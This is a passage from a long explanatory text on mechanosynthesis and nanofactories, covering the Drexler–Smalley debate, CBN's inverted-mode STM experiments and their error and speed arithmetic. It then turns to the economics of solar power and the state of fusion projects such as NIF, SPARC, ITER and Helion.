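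The design depends on machines working faster as they shrink. A one-metre robot arm whose hand moves at one metre per second takes about a second for each stroke. A one-micrometre arm whose hand moves at the same speed takes about a microsecond, so it can make about a million strokes a second. Drexler argued that a factory full of such arms would produce a million times more per kilogram of machinery.

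It also depends on keeping errors very rare. In a flask, molecules collide at random, and many collisions can produce something the chemist didn't want. In Drexler's factory, molecules would meet only where the machinery brought them together. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

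Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He credited *Engines of Creation* with starting his interest in nanotechnology, but decided assemblers were impossible. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, he answered "never" to the question of how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive.

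Finney (2001) quoted the main passages of Smalley's argument in a mailing-list post. Smalley pointed out that the bond between two atoms depends on the position of every other atom nearby. To control a reaction, he argued, a robot would therefore have to control all the atoms in a space about one nanometre across, with a separate arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they wouldn't all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. An atom might also stick to the arm and not come off, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

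Drexler replied that no proposed assembler had such fingers. Bonds to neighbouring atoms already hold each atom in a reactive molecule in place, so a tool only has to position the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes build precisely without gripping each atom.

Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but said they need water. A machine working in water, he said, could never make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern industry. He thought that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

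The argument about water was weak. Chipmakers grow silicon and deposit metals from gases, without water, and chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry solvents. In a letter of June 2004, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse the argument. Smalley had also used the finger problems to rule out robots that copy themselves, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that they are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to copying, which bacteria do without mechanical arms.

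His point about the short list was stronger, because only experiments could answer it and hardly anyone had done them. The US National Research Council took a similar view in *A Matter of Size*, its 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme. Its committee found that theorists could do the calculations, but nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would use. The committee neither endorsed nor ruled out the idea, and recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

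### Turning the microscope upside down

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, has now done such experiments with money from a banknote printer and the Canadian government. Its researchers include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have studied mechanosynthesis tools on paper and by computer since the early 2000s.

Researchers can move single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). The microscope moves a sharp metal needle across a surface, less than a nanometre above it. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current falls about tenfold each time the gap widens by a tenth of a nanometre, so the microscope can trace the outlines of single atoms. The needle can also push atoms around. In 1989 researchers at IBM used an STM to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms.

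When researchers use the needle for chemistry, its tip is one of the two ingredients in the reaction. This is a serious drawback because they rarely know exactly how the atoms at the tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

CBN solves this by swapping the two sides, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. The moving probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 mm high. The researchers heat it to 1,200 °C, which turns its tip into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. The probe faces a silicon wafer with tall molecules scattered across it. Each molecule has three legs that bond to the wafer, a rigid cage as a body, and a head of two carbon atoms protected by an iodine atom.

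These molecules are much sharper than the flattened pyramid, so when the pyramid passes over one, the molecule serves as the needle and the microscope produces an image of the pyramid. The same molecule can then react with the pyramid's flat tip, where the object is built. Because all the molecules have the same structure, the researchers know what is on both sides of the gap, and they can move to a fresh molecule after using one up.

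Barrera and colleagues first used the method to remove hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated tip. They stripped the iodine from a molecule, which left its end carbon atom ready to form a new bond. Then they lined up that carbon with one hydrogen atom on the tip, turned off the voltage and brought the two together. The hydrogen moved to the carbon in 27 of 28 trials.

Researchers have removed hydrogen from silicon with electric current since the 1990s, but in this experiment movement alone caused the reaction. The experiment ran at 4.4 K, or about −269 °C. When the two sides are too far apart, the atom has to cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, about 3,000 times the typical thermal energy at that temperature. In calculations, the barrier falls to zero as the gap closes.

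### One carbon transfer, step by step

Removing atoms can carve a shape, but a factory also has to add them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, which dates from May 2026. One transfer goes as follows:

1. The researchers use pulses of voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from the pyramid's tip. This leaves two silicon atoms, on opposite sides of a shallow trough, each with a free bond.
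2. Away from the building site, they raise the voltage until the molecule loses its iodine. The image it produces becomes blurrier in a characteristic way, which confirms that the carbon is exposed.
3. They centre the molecule under the two free bonds, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
4. They bring the pyramid towards the molecule, pull it back and take an image. If nothing has changed, they try again 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
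5. At the right depth, according to the team's simulations, the end carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the pyramid pulls away, the bond between the carbon pair and the molecule's cage snaps. The pair stays on the pyramid, tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
6. The researchers move to an unused molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The molecule could have kept its carbon, which is the sticky-fingers problem. The team calculated that the bond to the cage had a strength of 5.20 electronvolts and the new bond to silicon 5.14, so the bond to the cage should, if anything, have been slightly harder to break. In practice, it nearly always broke.

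The molecule can also add a second carbon pair to one already on the surface, making a chain of four atoms. Cowie and colleagues built two such chains side by side and measured the success rate of each transfer in repeated trials.

| Transfer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
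| Extend the other pair to four atoms | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives a 70% chance of completing the pattern without an error, assuming the transfers succeed or fail independently. The last rate is the least certain, with a 95% interval of 68% to 93%, and that alone would put the overall chance between 57% and 78%. In 9 of the 351 attempts, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of delivering its carbon.

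The team's largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. With a 93% success rate per pair, nine successes in a row should happen just over half the time. The single pairs lasted days to weeks in the microscope without visible change.

### Taking silicon away

The results depend heavily on how the researchers prepare the surface. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, with no hydrogen coating to block unwanted sites. The molecule delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the other attempts, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. At this success rate, the team could rarely plan more than about five operations in a row.

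They then redesigned the molecule so that it would mainly remove silicon. They shortened the legs and joined the head to the cage with a carbon atom, which holds the head more tightly than the original germanium atom. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K, and never left carbon behind. The higher temperature is useful because liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K, is much cheaper than liquid helium. The team used the new molecule to carve an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms in a row.

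Even after 100 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as low as about 96%. At that rate, 100 removals in a row would all succeed only about 2% of the time.

### What the experiments settle

The problems of fat and sticky fingers did not prevent these reactions. One molecule, held by its legs, was enough to control a reaction at a chosen site, and it released its load when it was supposed to. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics publication, concludes that the two problems turned out to be matters of design. Cryonicists have a reason to welcome that conclusion, since they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but it is right for these reactions.

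Smalley's list is still short. CBN has shown that it can remove hydrogen and silicon, and attach a carbon pair to silicon or to another carbon pair. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle worked out on paper a set of nine tools and 65 reaction sequences that should be enough to build diamond and recharge the tools. Most of those reactions have never been tried. According to Biostasis, CBN is now working on carbon groups that include hydrogen. Some of these have two different ends, so the researchers will have to control their orientation as well as their position.

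The evidence also comes from one company, CBN, which holds patents on the method. Blue and colleagues keep their underlying data private as CBN's intellectual property. They identify what they have built mainly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones. This method is reasonable, but another laboratory should repeat it.

A factory would need several things that CBN has not shown. Each molecule delivers carbon only once and weighs about 20 times as much as the two atoms it delivers, so a practical machine would have to reload its tools. The carbon patterns are a single layer on a flat surface, and nobody has yet built a solid block this way, let alone a gear or a motor. The microscope carries out one reaction at a time. It is also a large, conventionally built machine in a vacuum chamber, and it is far from being able to build another microscope.

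### The arithmetic of errors and speed

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a job of 100 steps would finish without an error only 0.07% of the time, or about once in 1,400 attempts. Better chemistry alone is unlikely to solve this. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, a machine could average no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps.

If a machine could detect and undo every failed step, a 93% success rate would mean only about 8% more attempts, plus the time for repairs. If it missed one failure in a thousand, the error rate per step would fall from 7% to 0.007%, and a job of 10,000 steps would succeed about half the time. Cells also rely on error correction. The enzyme that copies DNA gets roughly one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce this to about one in a billion.

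CBN's method already includes an inspection after each step, but undoing mistakes is harder. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, Blue's team removed it with the next. But if a tool tears out a silicon atom that should have stayed, the repair needs another tool that can put one back, and CBN has not reported such a tool.

Speed is an even bigger problem. Twelve grams of carbon, enough for a 60-carat diamond, contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms. An arm placing one atom a second would need 2 × 10¹⁶ years to build the diamond, more than a million times the age of the universe. Even at Drexler's rate of a million atoms a second, it would need 19 billion years. To finish in an hour, a factory would need about 170 trillion arms.

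People could not build that many arms one by one, so the machines would have to copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined an assembler of about a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second and so copy itself in 1,000 seconds. After 48 doublings, which would take a little over 13 hours, one assembler would become more than 170 trillion. This doubling is also why people worry about runaway self-replication. Every copy would have to get about a billion steps right or correct its errors.

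Researchers have demonstrated positioned covalent chemistry. *Nanosystems* has designs for bearings, gears and other parts, but nobody has worked out how to make a complete nanofactory step by step, so the factory is still conjecture.

### Building with DNA and proteins

Self-assembling molecules avoid the problem of speed. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology folded a long strand of DNA into smiley faces about 100 nanometres wide. Around 200 short strands acted as staples, each matching two or more places on the long strand and pulling them together. One small batch contained billions of faces. This method, DNA origami, can also make moving parts. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built an assembly line on which a DNA "walker" passed three stations. Each station could hand over a gold particle or withhold it, so the line could make eight different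 products.

Proteins are better building materials because they can speed up chemical reactions and form much stiffer machines. Drexler's 1981 article proposed starting with designed proteins, which was hardly possible then because nobody could reliably predict how a protein would fold. AI has largely solved that problem and can now propose entirely new proteins. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported AI-designed enzymes that carried out a multi-step reaction, although the best natural enzymes are far faster. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine made of computer-designed protein particles.

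So far, these products are soft and nearly all work in water, so Smalley's complaint about materials applies to them. Nobody has used them to build diamond or a silicon chip atom by atom. In 2003 Drexler saw them as a first stage, in which self-assembled machines would give chemists some control over position and help them build stiffer machines that offered more control. A nanofactory would need both the fine control of CBN's microscope, which can't build in large numbers, and the huge numbers that DNA and proteins offer with limited control.

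### An AI at the microscope

Mechanosynthesis by hand is slow, and AI has started to do some of the work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper with an ordinary STM needle. One program finds the molecules in an image, another assigns each to a target, and a third chooses the voltage, current and speed for dragging it there. The third program learned by trial and error, receiving up to 10 points for moving a molecule closer to its target and 100 for getting it within 0.3 nanometres, about the distance between neighbouring copper atoms.

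The system arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that made electrons on the copper surface behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that this took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 moves per molecule. Both the article and the original paper explain that a person had to step in when the needle's tip changed, although the article opens by describing 25 hours without a human operator. The researchers also had to retrain the system for a new needle, the same weakness that led CBN to turn the microscope upside down.

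Oak Ridge's task was much easier than CBN's. Carbon monoxide binds only weakly to copper, so the needle can slide it into place without building a new molecule. The experiment shows that AI can run a long sequence of moves and check each one, which any atom-by-atom factory would have to do.

### Robots in the blood and the brain

The best-known use for tiny machines is medicine. Doctors already inject particles that carry drugs or genetic instructions, but these drift with the blood and don't decide anything. DNA devices come a little closer to a robot. In 2018, researchers in China and at Arizona State University rolled sheets of DNA into tubes with a clotting enzyme inside. In mice, the tubes opened when they touched a protein found on tumour blood vessels, and the enzyme caused clots that cut off the tumours' blood supply. The tubes were built to respond to one signal and could not propel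 or steer themselves.

In 1998 Freitas published a more ambitious design, the "respirocyte", a hollow diamond sphere about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It would store oxygen under high pressure and carry over 200 times as much as the same volume of red blood cells. Each respirocyte would contain about 18 billion atoms, so building one at a rate of one atom a second would take 570 years, and a single injection would contain about five trillion of them. Medical nanobots of this kind would therefore require a nanofactory. Doctors would then have to find out whether the immune system tolerates them and how the body gets rid of broken ones.

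Kurzweil's brain nanobots, which are still conjectural, would travel through the smallest blood vessels and communicate with nearby neurons and with computers outside the head. Power would be a problem. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had its own device using a billionth of a watt, the devices would add 86 watts of heat to an organ that runs on about 20. Each device would need to use roughly a hundredth of that power and still send a signal out through the skull. The wireless sensors that researchers have tested in animals are still far too big for the smallest blood vessels, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. In 2016 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, read signals from rats' nerves and muscles with "neural dust", sensors about 3 mm long that communicate by ultrasound. In 2025 a team led from Cornell University reported recording brain activity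 in mice with an implant about 0.3 mm long.

### What a nanofactory would change

Manufacturing would change most directly. The price of a product would depend mainly on its raw materials, energy and design, since the same factory could make a shoe, a solar panel or another factory. Energy could be a small part of that price. If placing each atom wasted 5 electronvolts, about the energy of a strong chemical bond, making a kilogram of carbon products would take 11 kilowatt-hours, which costs a dollar or two at ordinary prices. Carbon is plentiful, and engineers could use diamond where they now use steel or aluminium. Products that need rare elements would still be expensive, as would land and personal care, because factories can't make them.

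Countries that depend on manufactured exports could lose much of their income, and so could their workers. Designs would become the valuable part of a product, and people would copy them as they now copy music and films. Weapons would become cheaper too. Drexler argued that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect disarm itself, so we might expect countries to race to develop it.

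In medicine, a nanofactory could make small batches of a drug as cheaply as large ones, which would help patients with rare diseases. Sensors small enough to stay in the bloodstream could detect an infection or a cancer long before symptoms appeared. To repair cells one by one, researchers would first need to know what a healthy cell looks like, and a nanofactory could not supply that knowledge. Doctors would also have to test each kind of machine in patients, which takes years.

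Computing would probably benefit first, because a few well-placed atoms can already be very valuable there. Researchers have used the scanning tunneling microscope to build transistors around a single phosphorus atom, and some designs for quantum computers depend on placing such atoms precisely. A process that takes a day to make one device is too slow for mass-produced goods such as shoes, but it might be acceptable for a quantum processor.

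With a full nanofactory, processors could be much smaller. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler designed a mechanical computer that used sliding rods instead of transistors. A processor with the equivalent of a million transistors would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide, run at a billion cycles a second and use about 60 billionths of a watt. Nearly 16 billion of them would fit in a cubic millimetre. Together they would give off about 940 watts of heat, about as much as a toaster, so designers would have to spread them out or run them more slowly.

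## Cheap energy: solar power and fusion

Even a nanofactory would need energy. Writers on the Singularity usually expect the price of energy to collapse, mostly because of solar power and fusion. Solar panels have been getting cheaper for fifty years and supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, while fusion machines have not yet supplied any.

### How production makes panels cheaper

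A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Cumulative production means everything ever made, not one year's output. The formula is

cost now = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024 and reduce cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original level.

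In 1976 solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 2019 dollars. By 2019 they cost 38 cents per watt, and total capacity had grown about two-million-fold, or 21 doublings. The price therefore fell by an average of nearly 24% with each doubling. At a learning rate of 20%, a watt would still have cost about a dollar in 2019.

The formula describes the fall in cost without explaining it. Costs fall partly because manufacturers learn by making panels, but also because they build bigger factories and governments pay for research. Lower costs also increase production, because cheaper panels sell better. In 2018 Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessica Trancik of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that research mattered most before 2001 and larger factories became more important afterwards.

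Doublings also take longer as the total grows. The world had nearly 3 terawatts of solar panels at the end of 2025. If companies keep adding about 650 gigawatts a year, the next doubling will take between four and five years and the one after that about nine.

Battery prices have recently fallen much faster than the formula predicts. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), from the energy think tank Ember, reports that battery costs fell 20% in 2024 and another 45% in 2025, to 44% of their 2023 level. At a 20% learning rate, that drop would require cumulative production to double nearly four times, growing about 13-fold in two years. Production grew far less than that. Cheap lithium and a price war among Chinese manufacturers probably explain much of the drop, and some of it could reverse.

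### What solar power costs

The usual measure of electricity's cost is the levelised cost, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a plant over all the electricity it will produce. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) puts the 2025 average for large new solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour (4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour). According to Balkan Green Energy News (2026), more than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened that year were cheaper than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in their market.

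Companies are installing solar panels rapidly. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* counts more than 500 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2025, nearly two-thirds of it in China. Ember's figure is 647 gigawatts, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. The figures probably differ mainly because Ember counts what the panels could generate, while IRENA counts what the plants can deliver to the grid. Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) reports that solar generation rose by 30% in a year and covered three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand.

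The cost of solar electricity has nevertheless stopped falling for now. It rose from $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $44 in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*. Panels have become so cheap that they are no longer the main expense. A large solar plant cost around $690 per kilowatt in 2024, of which the panels made up perhaps $100 to $200. The rest went on frames, cables, electronics, labour and permits.

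### Electricity at night

Suppose a mine in a sunny desert needs one kilowatt day and night, or 24 kilowatt-hours a day. Each kilowatt of solar panels produces about 5.5 kilowatt-hours a day, so the mine needs about five kilowatts of panels, allowing for losses. It also needs about 17 kilowatt-hours of batteries for the sixteen hours when the sun is low or down. At $690 per kilowatt for the solar plant and $125 per kilowatt-hour for installed batteries, the equipment costs about $5,600. If the owner pays this off over 20 years at 7% interest, the electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour before maintenance.

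That is close to IRENA's own range of $54 to $82 per MWh for round-the-clock solar power in very sunny regions. *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (pv magazine, 2026) compares this range with $70 to $85 for new coal plants in China and over $100 for new gas plants worldwide. The solar figure was above $100 in 2020, but solar power is now cheap in deserts even at night.

Interest rates strongly affect the result because nearly all the cost comes at the start. The mine's electricity would cost $43 per megawatt-hour at 3% and $85 at 12%. In *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024*, IRENA's director-general, La Camera (2025), warned that countries investors see as risky pay more for capital. Many of these countries are among the sunniest places on Earth.

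Clouds and winter are harder to deal with than night. Running the same one-kilowatt load through five dark days would take 120 kilowatt-hours of batteries. At $125 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, they would cost $15,000, nearly three times as much as the whole original system. Storing summer energy for winter is even more expensive. A battery used every day for 20 years goes through 7,300 cycles, so it costs under 2 cents for each kilowatt-hour stored. A battery that saves energy from June for December goes through only 20 cycles in that time, which raises the cost to $6.25 per kilowatt-hour. German panels produce only about a fifth as much in December as in June, so Germany also needs wind, imports, gas or some cheaper kind of storage.

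Most of the world has far fewer batteries than the desert mine. Companies installed about 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, enough to move 14% of that year's additional solar output from midday to other hours, according to ESD News' *Renewables meet 99% of global electricity demand growth*.

The levelised cost also leaves out delivery. American households pay around 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, about four times the average cost of generating solar power, partly to cover building and maintaining the wires. Delays in getting permits and grid connections raise the cost of generation too, and helped push the average for new US solar plants from $59 per megawatt-hour in 2023 to $70 in 2024, according to PV Tech's *IRENA*.

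Finding land for solar farms is mostly a local problem. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so generating all the world's electricity would take about 360,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Germany. The world has plenty of desert, but much of it is far from the people who want the electricity.

### What fusion needs

Fusion could in principle supply power at any hour, in any climate and on a small site. The easiest reaction joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and releases a neutron. The two nuclei repel each other because both have a positive charge, so the fuel must be hotter than 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei.

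Besides being hot, the plasma must be dense and keep its energy long enough. The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 how these conditions trade off. For the reaction to keep itself hot, density × temperature × confinement time must exceed a fixed threshold. A plasma at 150 million °C, with about 1/250,000 as many particles per cubic metre as ordinary air, would have to hold its heat for a little over two seconds. Machines that use magnets work in roughly this range. Lasers instead compress the fuel until it is many times denser than lead, so less than a billionth of a second is enough.

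Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q above 1 is a scientific milestone, but a power company cares about plant gain, the electricity produced divided by the electricity used. Roughly,

plant gain = (Q + 1) × heating efficiency × generating efficiency

Heating efficiency is the share of the input electricity that reaches the fuel. Generating efficiency is the share of the resulting heat that the plant turns into electricity, typically about 40%. The formula has Q + 1 because the heat put into the fuel comes out again along with the fusion energy.

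| | Fusion gain (Q) | Heating efficiency | Plant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best laser shot so far | 4.13 | 0.7% | 0.014 |
| Magnetic machine at break-even | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| Magnetic machine | 10 | 50% | 2.2 |
| Magnetic machine | 25 | 50% | 5.2 |
| Laser plant with much better lasers | 100 | 10% | 4 |

Even at Q = 10, a plant would have to use 45% of its electricity to run its heating system. Magnets, pumps and refrigerators would use some of the rest.

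### Net energy from lasers

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the only machine that has passed Q = 1. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fuel about the size of a peppercorn.

| Shot | Laser energy in | Fusion energy out | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2.05 MJ | 3.15 MJ | 1.5 |
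| July 2023 | 2.05 MJ | 3.88 MJ | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | 2.2 MJ | 5.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 MJ | 8.6 MJ | 4.1 |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) credits the last jump to a better-made target and improved delivery of the laser energy. An earlier test of the same design had produced 5 megajoules.

This is real progress, but it's a long way from a power station. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The record yield of 8.6 megajoules would bring about 25 litres of tap water to the boil or, through a turbine, make just under one kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth about 4 cents at the average cost of solar power. A power plant would have to fire around ten times a second, using targets that cost pennies each. NIF wasn't designed for this, since its main purpose is nuclear weapons research. In February 2026, its director reported that damage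 to the optics had led to a temporary limit on laser energy (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*).

### SPARC and ITER

Most other projects hold the plasma with magnets, usually in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. The best result so far is a Q of 0.67, which the Joint European Torus in England reached in 1997.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which MIT researchers founded in 2018, hopes to beat that with SPARC, a tokamak near Boston. SPARC uses a new kind of superconducting magnet to produce a field of up to 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 for the much larger international project ITER. The fusion power in each cubic metre of plasma rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so this difference would raise it about 28-fold, other things being equal ((12.2 ÷ 5.3)⁴ ≈ 28). A stronger field allows a far smaller and cheaper machine. CFS predicts 50 to 100 megawatts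 of fusion power and a Q above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

By August 2026 the company had tested 13 of the 18 main magnets. Shankland (2026), a company employee, wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC would start operating "in coming months" and that the design leaves a wide margin above Q = 1. The start date seems optimistic. CFS's chief executive said in August that the machine was about 80% complete, according to Trabish (2026) in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, and Fusion Energy Base gives early to mid 2027 for the end of construction. High-power shots would come after that. The margin is more believable, because SPARC relies on a type of plasma that physicists have studied for decades.

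ITER, which more than 30 countries are building in southern France, is also meant to reach Q = 10, producing 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Under the schedule its managers announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039. ITER won't generate electricity. If it did, 500 megawatts of heat would yield about 200 megawatts of electricity, less than the roughly 300 megawatts the site would use during a shot.

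SPARC won't generate electricity either. CFS plans to do that with ARC, a 400-megawatt plant in Virginia that it wants on the grid in the early 2030s. ARC would have to solve the problem of tritium supply, which SPARC can mostly avoid. A plant of that size would burn about 56 kilograms a year, about twice the world's civilian stock. Plants would therefore have to make their own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons always escape, so the lithium blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons. Nobody has run such a system at the scale of a power plant.

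### Helion's shortcut

Helion Energy, based near Seattle and backed by Sam Altman, wants to generate electricity from fusion without a turbine. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other, and magnets squeeze the merged ring until it fuses. As the plasma expands, it pushes back against the magnetic field and drives a current in the surrounding coils.

Recovering energy this way would make it much easier to break even. Suppose each pulse puts 100 units of energy into the plasma. If the coils recover 95% of all the energy in the plasma, including what fusion adds, fusion has to add only about 5 units for the machine to break even. It has to add about 18 units if they recover 85%, and 100 if they recover 50%. According to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*, Helion claims that the coils can recover over 95% and that, in its models,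 more than 85% of the plasma's energy becomes useful electricity.

Helion's prototype, Polaris, has reached 150 million °C and fused deuterium and tritium. Helion has published no results showing net electricity, and outside physicists doubt that it can produce any. Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics disputes the assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. John Slough, whose research led to Helion, thinks the violent collision makes the plasma unstable. In *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026), the French physicist Timothée Nicolas says the company's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude". Helion replies that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool or most instabilities can grow.

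That speed argument could be right, and Helion could largely settle the matter by publishing how much energy its coils recover. It has instead softened its goals. Polaris was supposed to show net electricity by 2024, but Helion now speaks only of "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while using far more electricity than it produced. Helion also dropped a promise that its first power plant, Orion, would produce electricity for Microsoft by 2028. Orion is now due to begin undefined "initial operations" that year and to reach its full 50 megawatts by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants from the Next* (2026).

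Lasers have therefore achieved fusion with Q above 1, and magnetic devices have been designed to do so. A tokamak power plant is also at the design stage, though its tritium supply needs a lot of work. Helion's plant is more speculative, because physicists dispute whether its plasma can behave as the design requires.

### Why electricity never became too cheap to meter

Fusion fuel would cost very little per unit of energy, but so did uranium when Lewis Strauss promised electricity "too cheap to meter" in 1954. Some historians think Strauss was talking about fusion, which his commission was secretly working on. The promise failed for fission because fuel is a small part of the cost. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which came into service in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts. At 7% interest over 40 years, construction alone comes to about $145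 per megawatt-hour, while uranium adds less than $10.

Nuclear reactors did not get cheaper with practice the way solar panels did. France built 58 reactors, and the later ones cost more than the early ones. Factories make panels by the billion and can try a new design within months, whereas crews build each reactor on site over many years, often as regulators change the rules. A fusion plant would probably be more like a reactor in this respect. It would also have to compete with falling solar prices. IRENA expects round-the-clock solar power to get about 40% cheaper by 2035, which would lower the $54 to $82 range to $32 to $49. Fusion would have a better chance in densely populated countries with little sun than in sunny ones.

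The same applies to two other sources that work at any hour. Advanced fission reactors use new coolants or come in smaller sizes. China has operated a small gas-cooled one commercially since December 2023, and the American company Oklo got clearance in July 2026 to start up a test reactor, according to World Nuclear News. For deep geothermal power, engineers drill into hot, dry rock, crack it and pump water through. Fervo Energy has demonstrated this with a 3.5-megawatt pilot in Nevada and is building a much larger plant in Utah. Another company, Quaise, wants to reach far hotter rock by melting a hole with microwaves, but by 2025 it had drilled only about 100 metres of the many kilometres needed.

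Solar power has come closest to fulfilling Strauss's promise of electricity "too cheap to meter", though only for a few hours at a time. Wholesale electricity prices in Germany were below zero for 457 hours in 2024, mostly when the sun was shining. In 2025 the Australian government announced that retailers in some regions would have to offer three free hours of electricity in the middle of the day to households with meters that record when they use it.

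### What free energy would be worth

If energy makes up about 5% of the economy's costs, then supplying it takes about 5% of the economy's workers, machines and materials. Free energy would release them for other work, and output would rise by about 5% (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05). The world economy usually grows that much in less than two years.

This figure can be small even though every factory and hospital depends on energy, because people value additional energy less than the energy they already use. A long blackout would certainly cost far more than 5% of output, since people would lose uses they badly need. When energy becomes cheaper, they add uses they could previously do without, and few would heat their homes to 30 °C just because the heating was free.

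Larger gains would have to come from things people rarely do now because they take too much energy. The table shows what the electricity for four of them would cost at $44 per megawatt-hour, with rough total costs for comparison.

| Use | Electricity needed | Cost of electricity | Total cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater | 3 kWh | $0.13 | about $0.50 |
| Making a litre of jet fuel from water and CO₂ | 20 kWh | $0.88 | $2 to $6 |
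| Removing a tonne of CO₂ from the air | 2,000 kWh | $88 | $500 to $1,000 |
| Running a high-end AI chip for a year | 11,000 kWh | $480 | about $8,000 |

In each case, equipment costs more than electricity. A kilogram of irrigated wheat needs roughly a cubic metre of water and sells for about 20 cents. Even with free electricity, desalinating that much water would cost about 37 cents, so farmers could not profitably grow wheat with it, though they might grow tomatoes. The companies building AI data centres are desperate for electricity mainly because they can't get enough of it quickly. Its price matters much less to them than the price of chips.

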